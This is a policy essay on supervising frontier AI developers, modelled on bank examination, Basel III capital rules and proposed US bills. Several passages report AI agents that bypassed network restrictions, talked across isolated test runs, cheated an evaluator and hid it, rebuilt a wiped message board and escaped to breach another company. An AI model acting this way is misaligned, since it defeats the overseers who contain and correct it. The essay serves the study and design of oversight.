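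Wills concludes that frontier developers meet all three conditions. The claim that nothing else would work is only partly right for hacking. A fixed rule would work well enough for some duties, such as reporting the theft of a model's weights within five days, but it would work badly for judging whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, because that depends on what the model can do. It is harder to know in advance whether supervision could achieve its aim, since that depends on hiring people who understand the models and will act on what they find.

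Under Wills's scheme, supervisors would begin by collecting regular reports on safety measures and test results, asking follow-up questions and passing good practice from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay, prohibit or reverse a deployment, or order changes to the model. In extreme cases, they could revoke the developer's licence.

Supervisors could also stagger a release to give safety-critical institutions time to adapt. If a model finds software flaws, hospitals, banks and the makers of widely used software might get access several weeks before anyone else, so that they have time to patch.

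Wills acknowledges several drawbacks besides unpredictability. Officials may become too deferential to companies that pay far higher salaries, or so zealous that they hold back useful products. Their access to company information would also make them a target for hackers, as it would an SRO, and their files might contain working exploits for unpatched flaws. Officials could reduce the danger by examining models at the developer's offices and never taking a copy of the weights.

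### Teams that follow one developer all year

A supervisor could have all these powers and still visit only once a year. The argument for continuous monitoring is that a model can become more dangerous between visits. Developers concentrate their safety tests around releases, but they often use their best models internally first, and a model can escape or be stolen before its release.

The incident that led to the Hugging Face breach developed over about two months. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The agents had bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents used, but they built a new one within days of the tests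 restarting.

An official with standing access might have seen the same traffic in May, but may not have understood it, since OpenAI's own engineers did not. More realistically, an outsider might have asked in June what the engineers had done about it.

Officials can monitor a developer continuously without reading everything. Bank supervisors combine frequent routine data and regular meetings with occasional detailed investigations. Similarly, an AI supervisor might receive a weekly summary of alerts from a developer's internal monitoring, and ask for the full logs or try to repeat a test when something looked odd.

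A dedicated team also learns how one company works, including which managers answer candidly. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest American banking groups. Assigning 20 people to each of five frontier developers would take 100 people, about as many technical specialists as AISI has and two and a half times the AI safety staff of the EU's AI Office. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, they would cost $100 million a year, nearly seven times CAISI's budget. A government could afford that, but only while few companies can build frontier models.

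Teams that each watch one company can miss a problem that all the companies share. Bank supervisors learned this in the 2008 financial crisis and now do more horizontal examinations, which review the same issue across several banks, such as the ECB's comparison of banks' action plans. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic voluntarily searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found break-ins by its own models. A supervisor could have told every AI developer to do the same search that week.

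Close contact also makes officials more likely to adopt the company's point of view. Wills's remedies include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, and appointing someone to argue the opposite case. However, officials who rotate out take with them much of the knowledge that justified a dedicated team.

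### Starting with principles and moving towards rules

Supervisors still need a standard to hold developers to, and legislators can write it broadly or narrowly. A broad principle might require a developer to keep its model's weights secure, while a narrow rule might require two named employees to approve every copy. An inspector can easily tell whether a company has followed the rule, but a thief may steal the weights in a way the rule doesn't cover. The principle would cover that theft too, though the company and the inspector may disagree about what it requires.

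*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start mostly with principles, closely check how developers comply with them, and urgently hire people who can do the checking. Governments could write a few rules immediately, for instance on what kinds of information developers must report, and add more as good practice became clear.

Before deploying a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that some regulators could work permanently in developers' offices. They base their advice on seven assumptions:

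- The risks change quickly and nobody understands them well.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

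They accept that the conflict between developers' incentives and the public interest could support either principles or rules. A company that wants to cut corners can interpret a principle generously, but it can also follow a rule to the letter while ignoring its purpose. If their other assumptions proved wrong, they would favour more rules. American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, starting with concrete rules and later adding principles.

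The assumption about expertise has weakened since 2024, at least in Britain, where AISI now employs people who can test models themselves. Hacking is also easier to measure than many other AI risks, because a model either takes over a test network or doesn't. Regulators could therefore write some rules for it early, such as a minimum number of attempts in each test. They should be more careful about naming a specific test in those rules, because AISI's hardest range in April was too easy for the best models by December.

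Wills, Schuett and Anderljung have all published through GovAI, so their agreement is weaker support for supervision than it would be from unconnected researchers.

### How resident bank examiners work

US law lets national bank examiners investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has long based examiners inside the largest banks, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices. An examiner's location matters less in banking than at a nuclear power plant, where resident inspectors watch physical equipment. AI is probably closer to banking, except when officials need to examine a model's weights.

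Suppose an examiner learns that a bank takes six weeks to install urgent patches. The examiner requests the records, interviews the staff responsible and asks managers why they accepted the delay. If the answers are poor, the supervisor sends the bank a written finding. The Federal Reserve calls an ordinary finding a "matter requiring attention" and a more pressing one a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank has to propose a remedy and a date for completing it, and the finding stays open until supervisors are satisfied that the remedy works.

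Bank supervisors' findings are confidential, and banks may not publish them without permission. Managers can therefore admit a problem without alarming depositors. In AI, confidentiality would also keep descriptions of weak safeguards away from attackers. But outsiders can't tell when supervisors have left a serious finding unresolved for two years.

If the bank does too little, supervisors can lower its confidential rating, which may limit its expansion, and ask its directors to sign an informal agreement. After that, they can issue a public order, fine the bank, remove executives or restrict its business. In 2018, after a scandal over fake accounts, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. It lifted the limit in June 2025. A similar order could let a developer keep selling its current model but bar it from releasing a more capable one until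 it had secured its test environment.

There is some evidence that close supervision works. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), compared similar American banks that received different amounts of supervisory attention. Banks that received more attention made safer loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. The study began at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks itself. Its matched comparison is still better evidence than a list of famous failures, because supervisory findings are confidential and the public mostly hears about supervision when it fails.

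Examiners also have critics within government. In October 2025, two of the three federal bank regulators proposed to reserve formal findings for violations of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. They wanted examiners to spend less time on policies and paperwork. An AI supervisor could face the same criticism if its staff asked for dozens of documents but never tested the developer's safeguards.

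### Why supervisors acted too late at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed in March 2023 after more than a year of warnings from its supervisors. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the authorities closed the bank the next day.

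Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published the Fed's review that April. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In November 2021, supervisors criticised its plans for coping with a loss of funding. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, they noticed problems with how it managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They were still preparing to downgrade the related rating when the bank failed.

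The review gave several reasons for the delay. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, so the Federal Reserve moved it to a team that handled larger banks. The new team did not issue its first full set of ratings until August 2022. Supervisors looked for consensus and kept gathering evidence after the weaknesses were clear. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting. Congress and the Federal Reserve had also relaxed the rules for banks of this size in 2018 and 2019.

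Barr favoured stricter rules for such banks, so his emphasis on the relaxed rules deserves some caution. But the dates of the findings don't depend on his opinion, and they reflect poorly on the supervision. The supervisors had access to the bank, knew about several of its main weaknesses and had the power to do more.

Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023, is a similar case. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the Swiss supervisor expressed concerns about the bank for years and used many of its broad powers, but never the most severe ones. After the collapse, the supervisor also said that it needed stronger powers.

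A supervisor of AI developers would have less time to act than bank supervisors had. Silicon Valley Bank failed sixteen months after the criticisms of its funding, whereas OpenAI's models went from failing Zero Energy to beating it in less than five months. A statute could set a deadline for each serious finding, after which officials must either escalate it or record why they haven't. It could also require one supervisory team to stay responsible for a company until the next team is ready to take over. Otherwise, a law with different requirements for small and large developers could leave a gap in supervision when a developer grows, as happened when Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its first team.

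### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three substantial plans for a federal AI supervisor. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws, so New York's reporting rules could stay in force.

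| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Power to block | The government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |
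| Status | Revised text released in November | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these proposals. Trahan (a Democrat) and Jay Obernolte (a Republican) introduced the original version on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that it turned one part of their draft Great American AI Act into a bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the original would vary developers' duties by size, and that these duties would include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to prevent a patchwork of state laws.

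Trahan's revision makes the federal requirements a minimum that states may exceed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it also adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that builds more capable AI. The revision has no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have no common minimum to enforce. Obernolte was still discussing the revision with Trahan but had not formally joined it.

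Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it a licensing law. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. With a statute, developers would at least know whom to ask for approval. But the regulator would still need other powers to deal with a model that became better at hacking after approval.

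The SAFE AI Act draft most closely resembles bank examination. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release, and the models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. It could use this power to stop a company from fully automating its AI research.

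The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If OpenAI's models escaped again and breached another company, that company could sue OpenAI for damages. This liability would probably not help a bank attacked by a criminal using a model, because the model would have done what its user intended. For those attacks, the power to block a model's release matters more than the threat of damages.

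Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. There is a reasonable case for the delay, since the government would have to find and vet evaluators before placing them in companies. But during those 18 months, officials might be able to halt a model without having anyone inside the company to tell them when to do so.

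None of the three plans was law. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy had published only an outline on 19 November, which Jacobs's office announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Their discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Maloy is a Republican, so theirs was the only one with support from both parties. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. The sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

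California may move first. Its own proposals, published in November, include independent monitors inside AI laboratories and emergency shutdowns.

### How staff can bring problems to a supervisor

Supervisors depend heavily on what employees tell them. A company chooses and edits the documents it sends, and even a team of 20 could read only a small part of them. An engineer who knows that a hacking test ended early, or that a manager reclassified an incident as minor, can save an examiner months of work by saying so, but many engineers will keep quiet if they expect to lose their jobs for it.

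The question of whether government supervisors should have standing access to developers became more pressing on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

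The three dispute that. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that one of them blamed the dismissals on "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

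Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to control details of its security and unreleased models, and an employee can break a reasonable confidentiality policy while trying to raise a real problem. Whatever happened, other employees now have reason to think carefully before they speak to an outside evaluator.

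A public supervisor could make it clearer what staff may disclose. If a law let officials interview staff, an engineer who answered their questions truthfully would be complying with a legal request. METR has no such power. California's whistleblower protections cover reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people within the company, so they probably don't cover a conversation with METR. A new law could extend them to reports made to accredited evaluators, and require the evaluators to protect the information as carefully as the developer does.

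Employees need legal protection as well as a number to call. Federal law already protects bank employees who report possible violations to regulators and nuclear workers who raise safety concerns. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers record who challenged an important decision before the company made it. The supervisor would see the names, but the public would see only that somebody had objected and what happened next. In a team of five, though, managers may guess who objected. Officials could make guessing harder by routinely interviewing everyone on the team.

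### Who should be able to stop a release

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a person who can only warn, audit or publish does not have control. To have control, they say, someone must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time to make a difference. In their view, independent evaluators can look and warn while developers build and make the decisions, and no laboratory has yet said who outside the company can stop anything.

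They would put a team inside each laboratory, with employee access, and pay it from a fund to which all the participating laboratories contribute. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. One person, who does not report to the chief executive, could halt three kinds of action:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computation;
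- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox.

The power over training and agents is useful because a ban on release would not have stopped the summer's escapes. If the team found that agents had reached the internet from a test environment, it could halt the tests that day, and the developer could appeal quickly. Only the independent body could extend the emergency stop. The record would include a name and a reason for each override and for each decision by the team not to act. Such a record might have exposed the delays at Silicon Valley Bank earlier.

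They also want each laboratory to publish how long it took to build each new generation of models and how long independent experts took to check it. Before it knows the results, the laboratory would have to state which checks must finish before it takes the next step. They acknowledge that a long check can still be a bad one, but outsiders could take a widening gap between the two times as a warning that developers were building new models before anyone had dealt with the problems in the old ones.

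The proposal would introduce these arrangements in three stages. A laboratory could begin alone by publishing who holds each power and whether anyone has ever used or tested it. A contract would then give an outsider the power to stop, and legislation would make the arrangement permanent. Three of the four authors disclose that they have some interest in the proposal because they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

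A contract could be in place much sooner than a federal statute. Anthropic has already promised evaluators access and would need to add a clause giving someone the power to order a halt. Few developers would accept such a clause unless others did too, so Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that it take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed. Without a statute, the agreement would also face the antitrust problem that Thomas raised.

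Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a precedent in banking. Before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's banks belonged to a clearing house that inspected any member whose soundness was in doubt. It published its findings and could suspend or expel a bank that failed. Expulsion hurt because banks used the clearing house to settle payments with one another. An AI developer would lose much less by leaving an agreement, unless cloud companies, insurers or large customers refused to deal with developers that left. The clearing house also had little control over institutions outside it, and in the panic of 1907 the worst runs were on trust companies, most of which were not members.

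Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract would be least effective when it was most needed, because a laboratory facing a costly halt to its work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They therefore want legislation to follow, with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

Legislation could also make a dangerous release harder to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably do this. It is an opinion article, but the concern is reasonable. The Commerce Department stopped two models in a day with export controls, and a statute that replaced this improvised power with a slow court case would protect developers better but the public less. Congress could let officials order a short emergency stop, give the developer a quick hearing before a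 judge, and have the stop expire unless the officials produced their evidence.

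## A proposal to apply bank capital rules to AI risk

Resident examiners practise microprudential supervision, which means checking whether each institution is sound by itself. Macroprudential supervision means monitoring risks building up across many institutions. Bank regulators paid less attention to it before the 2008 financial crisis.

Both are necessary because a decision that is sensible for one institution can be dangerous if many make it at once. A bank that is short of cash can usually sell some bonds safely. If fifty banks sell the same bonds in the same week, the price collapses, and banks that sold nothing lose money too. Similarly, if several AI developers build their agents on the same software, a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on the others' models before any of the companies has finished its review.

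Mehta proposes a system for spotting and limiting such shared risks. Much of its design comes from Basel III, the international bank rules.

### How the Basel III rules work

Regulators agreed on the Basel III standards after the 2008 crisis. The Basel Committee, which wrote them, has no power over banks, so each country's authorities put the standards into their own rules. A bank must fund itself partly with capital, and the amount depends on how risky its assets are.

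To work this out, the bank multiplies the value of each asset by a risk weight and adds up the results. For example, it might have £100 million of business loans with a weight of 100% and £100 million of mortgages with a weight of 35%:

risk-weighted assets = (£100 million × 100%) + (£100 million × 35%) = £135 million

At the basic minimum of 8%, the bank needs £10.8 million of capital. If it replaced the mortgages with more business loans, it would need £16 million, even though it had not grown.

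Basel III adds buffers on top of the minimum capital requirement. When lending is growing unusually fast, national authorities can raise the countercyclical buffer, normally to as much as 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. They can release it in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. Their main guide is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far total lending as a share of GDP is from its long-run trend. Authorities must consider the gap but don't have to follow it mechanically. The largest and most interconnected banks must hold a further buffer because their failure would do the most damage.

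### From a dangerous finding to a response

One part of Mehta's system gets reports of danger to people who can act on them, and the other sets how tightly a developer must control a model, based on three measures. At first, the system would cover only models that developers use for their own research, testing and production, where few existing rules apply.

If a developer's evaluation team finds that an internal research agent can take over a well-secured network, the team is the "finder" in Mehta's terms, which come from a 2024 proposal by the Federation of American Scientists. Contractors, independent researchers and government testers could also be finders.

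The team sends a report to a government coordinator. It describes where the developer uses the model, what the model did in the test, who has access to it and how the developer monitors it. The report also gives the model's scores on the three measures, but leaves out its weights and any user data.

The coordinator decides how urgent the report is, based on how much damage the model could do, whether a security breach has already happened, and whether other developers have reported anything similar. It then sends the report to a group of "defenders" who specialise in cyber threats. They include government evaluators, outside experts and developers' staff on rotation, who must step aside if the report concerns their own employer.

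The defenders follow a plan they wrote in advance. They might cut the model off from other networks, revoke some people's access to it and privately tell software makers about any new flaws. The most severe cases go to the National Security Council, which advises the president.

A coordinator might have helped during the two months that OpenAI took to understand the traffic behind the Hugging Face breach. It could have connected that traffic to any similar report from Anthropic, but only if OpenAI's engineers had considered the traffic worth reporting.

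For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security receive the reports and CAISI evaluate them. Neither has the power to require them, so the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot. The bureau is an awkward choice because it administers the Commerce Department's export controls, and after what happened to Anthropic in June, a developer might hesitate to volunteer an alarming test result to it. Mehta would make AISI the coordinator in Britain and the AI Office the coordinator in the EU.

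### The three measures

Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the effective amount of computation used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system built so far. R is its reach, the share of systems and users it could affect, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model.

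A completely isolated model would have a reach of 0 and therefore a score of 0. Mehta avoids this by setting a small minimum reach for very capable models. OpenAI's escaped models show why a minimum is necessary, but a small one would still have given them a low score until they got out.

Cumulative red-team hours measure how much time experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses. Each tester's hours count for more if the tester is independent and has good access:

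weighted hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Both weights have a maximum of 1. Testers who can examine the model's internal workings get an access weight of 1.0, and those who can retrain it get 0.7. Testers who can only send the model requests get 0.4 if the developer lets them send an unusually large number, and 0.2 otherwise.

The alignment robustness score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, and a higher score is better. Testers try to trick the model and give it long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. They check whether it still refuses forbidden requests, follows its developer's policies and uses its tools with restraint. Mehta does not give a formula for combining these results into one number.

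A model with high compute-at-risk, too few weighted hours or low robustness needs a larger safety buffer. The buffer consists of extra testing, audits and restrictions on what the model may do, whereas a bank's buffer is money.

### A worked example

Mehta applies the measures to a hypothetical agent, Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside a major developer. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. It has many tools and persistent memory but cannot deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Only staff use it, but it can write to a pipeline that feeds the company's production systems, so its reach is 0.15.

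best estimate = 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so Model X would seem to fall below it. But the estimates are uncertain, partly because the developer has not fully disclosed which tools the model can use. Autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper limits, so that developers pay a price for secrecy:

cautious estimate = 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10^25

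This puts Model X in the strictest tier. Mehta attributes the result to partial disclosure, but disclosing the tools alone would not change it. Even if the developer proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, a reach of 0.25 would give 5.25 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold. The developer would also have to show more precisely which systems the model could affect.

Three groups have tested Model X:

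| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X has had too little testing. Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75, because it behaves less reliably on long tasks. Together, the results trigger four controls:

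- The model may send data out of its network only to approved destinations.
- It may not write to the production pipeline until an independent audit is complete.
- The developer may not give it more users or tools.
- Independent evaluators must test it before the coordinator reconsiders its tier.

An inspector could check fairly easily whether these controls were in place. Blocking the pipeline would be especially useful for cybersecurity, since a compromised agent could otherwise insert a flaw into the company's products.

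### How well the measures would work

Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders and the thresholds as illustrative. In this example, Model X would fail even if every tester had full access, because the total would be only 720 weighted hours. But if the independence weight for the developer's own team were 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 and Model X would pass. Mehta offers no evidence for preferring either number.

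The weights give developers a good reason to grant the government institute full access, because each hour of its time would then count two and a half times as much. The developer could also make up the shortfall with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, although the fourth control would still require an independent evaluation.

Counting hours of testing also doesn't measure what the testers found, so a thousand hours that revealed ten ways to steal data would count the same as a thousand that revealed none. Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model is not always safer, and suggests discounting hours that testers spend repeating one another's work. It is also unclear how to count testing by AI agents, which can attack a system for hours without an expert present. A supervisor would learn more by also seeing a list of the findings and which ones the developer had fixed.

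None of the three measures directly captures how good a model is at hacking. Like the EU's computation threshold, compute-at-risk could miss a small model trained specifically to hack.

The scales for autonomy and reach are also a problem because they are relative. If every developer's agents became twice as autonomous within a year, Model X's successor would still score 0.70, because the most autonomous system would have advanced just as far. Compute-at-risk would rise if developers used more computation in training, but not because of the shared increase in autonomy. Relative scales are useful for comparing developers, but a macroprudential supervisor most needs to notice changes that affect all of them.

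Mehta's Capability Surge Index partly fixes this problem. The coordinator uses it, as the counterpart of the credit-to-GDP gap, to judge when to consider tightening controls across the whole industry. Its main input, the growth in compute-at-risk at the most important developers, has the same weakness, but the index also tracks how fast models improve on standard tasks for agents and whether they cross danger thresholds that the coordinator set in advance.

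These additional inputs would reveal a shared increase as long as the tests stayed the same. For example, a threshold based on Zero Energy would have recorded the jump that OpenAI's Astra models made. Controls on a model can also tighten as soon as it crosses a threshold. The repair should therefore work reasonably well for hacking, which is easier to test than many other risks. But once models pass a test every time, it can no longer show improvement, so testers would have to keep building harder ones.

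The coordinator would also look for signs that developers share a weakness, such as the same kind of jailbreak working on two developers' models. To do this well, it would need to know which developers use the same training data, cloud companies and software tools. Mehta acknowledges that the necessary measurements don't exist yet, and that banking took decades to develop its own.

### How the scheme could fail

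Mehta lists seven ways the scheme could go wrong and considers gaming of the measures the most important structurally. Banks have often used their own models to calculate conveniently low risk weights. In response, Basel's latest reforms set a floor on a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets at 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. Mehta similarly proposes publishing standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, requiring developers to disclose both their own score and the standard one, and letting outside auditors check them.

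The government could also abuse the system. It might use safety reports to spy on developers, demand secret access to their models or punish companies it disliked. Mehta's proposal would legally limit what officials may do with the reports, create an oversight board and let developers challenge decisions in court. The scheme would also expire unless legislators renewed it.

The other five dangers are:

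- Developers might gain too much influence over the coordinator.
- Small companies might be unable to afford compliance.
- Developers might move to countries with weaker rules.
- Strict rules might slow useful research or drive it out of sight.
- Developers might rush to pass a milestone before tighter controls applied, or hide that they had passed it.

To discourage that rush, Mehta would mostly raise requirements gradually, based on recent trends. But the system would also tighten controls immediately when a model crosses a danger threshold, which gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly for dangerous abilities. Independent testing would help counter that incentive.

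The scheme has not been tested. Mehta proposes a pilot at one laboratory and exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. The scenarios include an insider trying to steal an internal agent, an attack on the software a developer uses for training, and a sudden jump in ability at several laboratories. Organisers would measure how quickly the coordinator sorted the reports, how long the attackers remained inside and how many developers adopted the recommended fixes. They would compare the results with those under present arrangements.

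Such exercises could show whether the reporting system works, but not whether a model scoring 0.62 for robustness is more dangerous than one scoring 0.75. To find out, researchers would have to score many real models and check whether those with worse scores caused more incidents. They could sensibly start with the models that escaped in the summer of 2026.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. A bank's accounts have to balance, which helps auditors check them, but nothing similar constrains a developer's claims about what its model can do. AI abilities can change within weeks, while lending booms usually last years. In a panic, a central bank can lend to banks that run short of cash, but nobody has an equivalent remedy once a dangerous model has spread. Mehta also concedes that precise-looking scores could create false confidence. That is a good reason to start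 with the reporting system, which could be useful even if the scores turned out to be poor.

### What financial supervisors can measure now

Financial supervisors can already collect some simpler data on shared risk. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), published in October of that year, suggests indicators of how much finance depends on outside AI suppliers. They include:

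- the share of firms' AI applications that come from outside suppliers;
- the number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier, or on several closely connected ones;
- the number of systemically important firms that use outside AI for critical operations;
- the cost of switching to another supplier and the time it would take.

Supervisors can ask banks for most of this information, and they already have some of it in reports on suppliers and incidents. If eight of a country's ten largest banks relied on the same model to screen payments, supervisors could see this in a register of critical services without having to estimate the model's autonomy.

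British data show the value of tracking such figures. In a 2024 survey that the FSB cites, the three most popular suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of the suppliers firms named, up from 18% in 2022. However, firms considered only about 16% of their AI uses from outside suppliers highly important, so the growing concentration did not yet mean that a supplier's failure would stop essential services.

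The FSB also surveyed its members about their monitoring and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Fewer than half collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. The authorities' surveys generally left out AI suppliers. Definitions also varied, with some firms counting models they had bought and modified as their own. Authorities had also made little progress in judging how easily a bank could replace its supplier.

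Like the designation of critical suppliers, these indicators are based on dependence, so a model that no bank uses would barely appear in them. The FSB also suggests counting AI-related attacks on financial firms, but that count would rise only after attackers began using the new ability.

The indicators are more useful for planning how to cope with a failure. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Andrew Bailey told firms and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". A register of shared suppliers would help supervisors choose realistic scenarios. If Mehta's scheme later expanded to released models, the same register could help the coordinator estimate how widely they are used in finance.

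### How politics affects which companies count as important

Mehta would also apply stricter requirements to "systemically important AI institutions". These are developers whose failure or compromise would seriously harm the rest of the AI industry because of what their models can do, how much computing power they control or how many other companies depend on them. The idea comes from the stricter rules for the largest banks. But the American experience of designating financial companies other than banks suggests that the choice of developers could depend heavily on who is in power.

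After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council can place a large non-bank, such as an insurer, under the Federal Reserve's supervision. This takes a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary's. The power covers only companies engaged mainly in financial activities, so the council could not use it on Anthropic or OpenAI.

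The council must decide that a company could threaten the country's financial stability, and it defines such a threat in its own guidance. The 2019 guidance required a threat severe enough to seriously damage the wider economy (Federal Register, 2026). In 2023 the council lowered the threshold to events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity. In March 2026 it proposed returning to the 2019 standard.

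Under the proposal, the council would first try to deal with a risky activity across the whole industry. It would designate a company only if that failed and the expected benefits justified the costs. It would also estimate how likely the company was to get into trouble, which the British Treasury does not have to do when it designates a critical technology supplier.

The law firm Debevoise says in *Back to the Future* (2026) that the proposal would scrap the Biden administration's approach and largely restore that of the first Trump administration. ICI, which represents the fund industry, welcomed it in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) as more transparent and better tailored. Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, warned in *FSOC’s Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) that it would weaken the council's power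 to protect the financial system from large non-banks. According to the U.S. Treasury, the council reviewed the public's comments in July and was still working towards a final version.

Changing the guidance has had less effect than either side might have expected. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the council has not designated a nonbank company for more than a decade, and that the last designated companies lost the label during Trump's first term. The council therefore designated no companies even under the easier 2023 standard.

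The same could happen to a list of systemically important AI developers. Congress could reduce the risk by writing measurable criteria into the law and requiring the supervisor to explain publicly why it had not designated a company that met them. But specific criteria might go out of date quickly, as computation thresholds have. Mehta's expiry date would force legislators to reconsider a scheme that officials had abused, but it would also let opponents end a good one by blocking its renewal.
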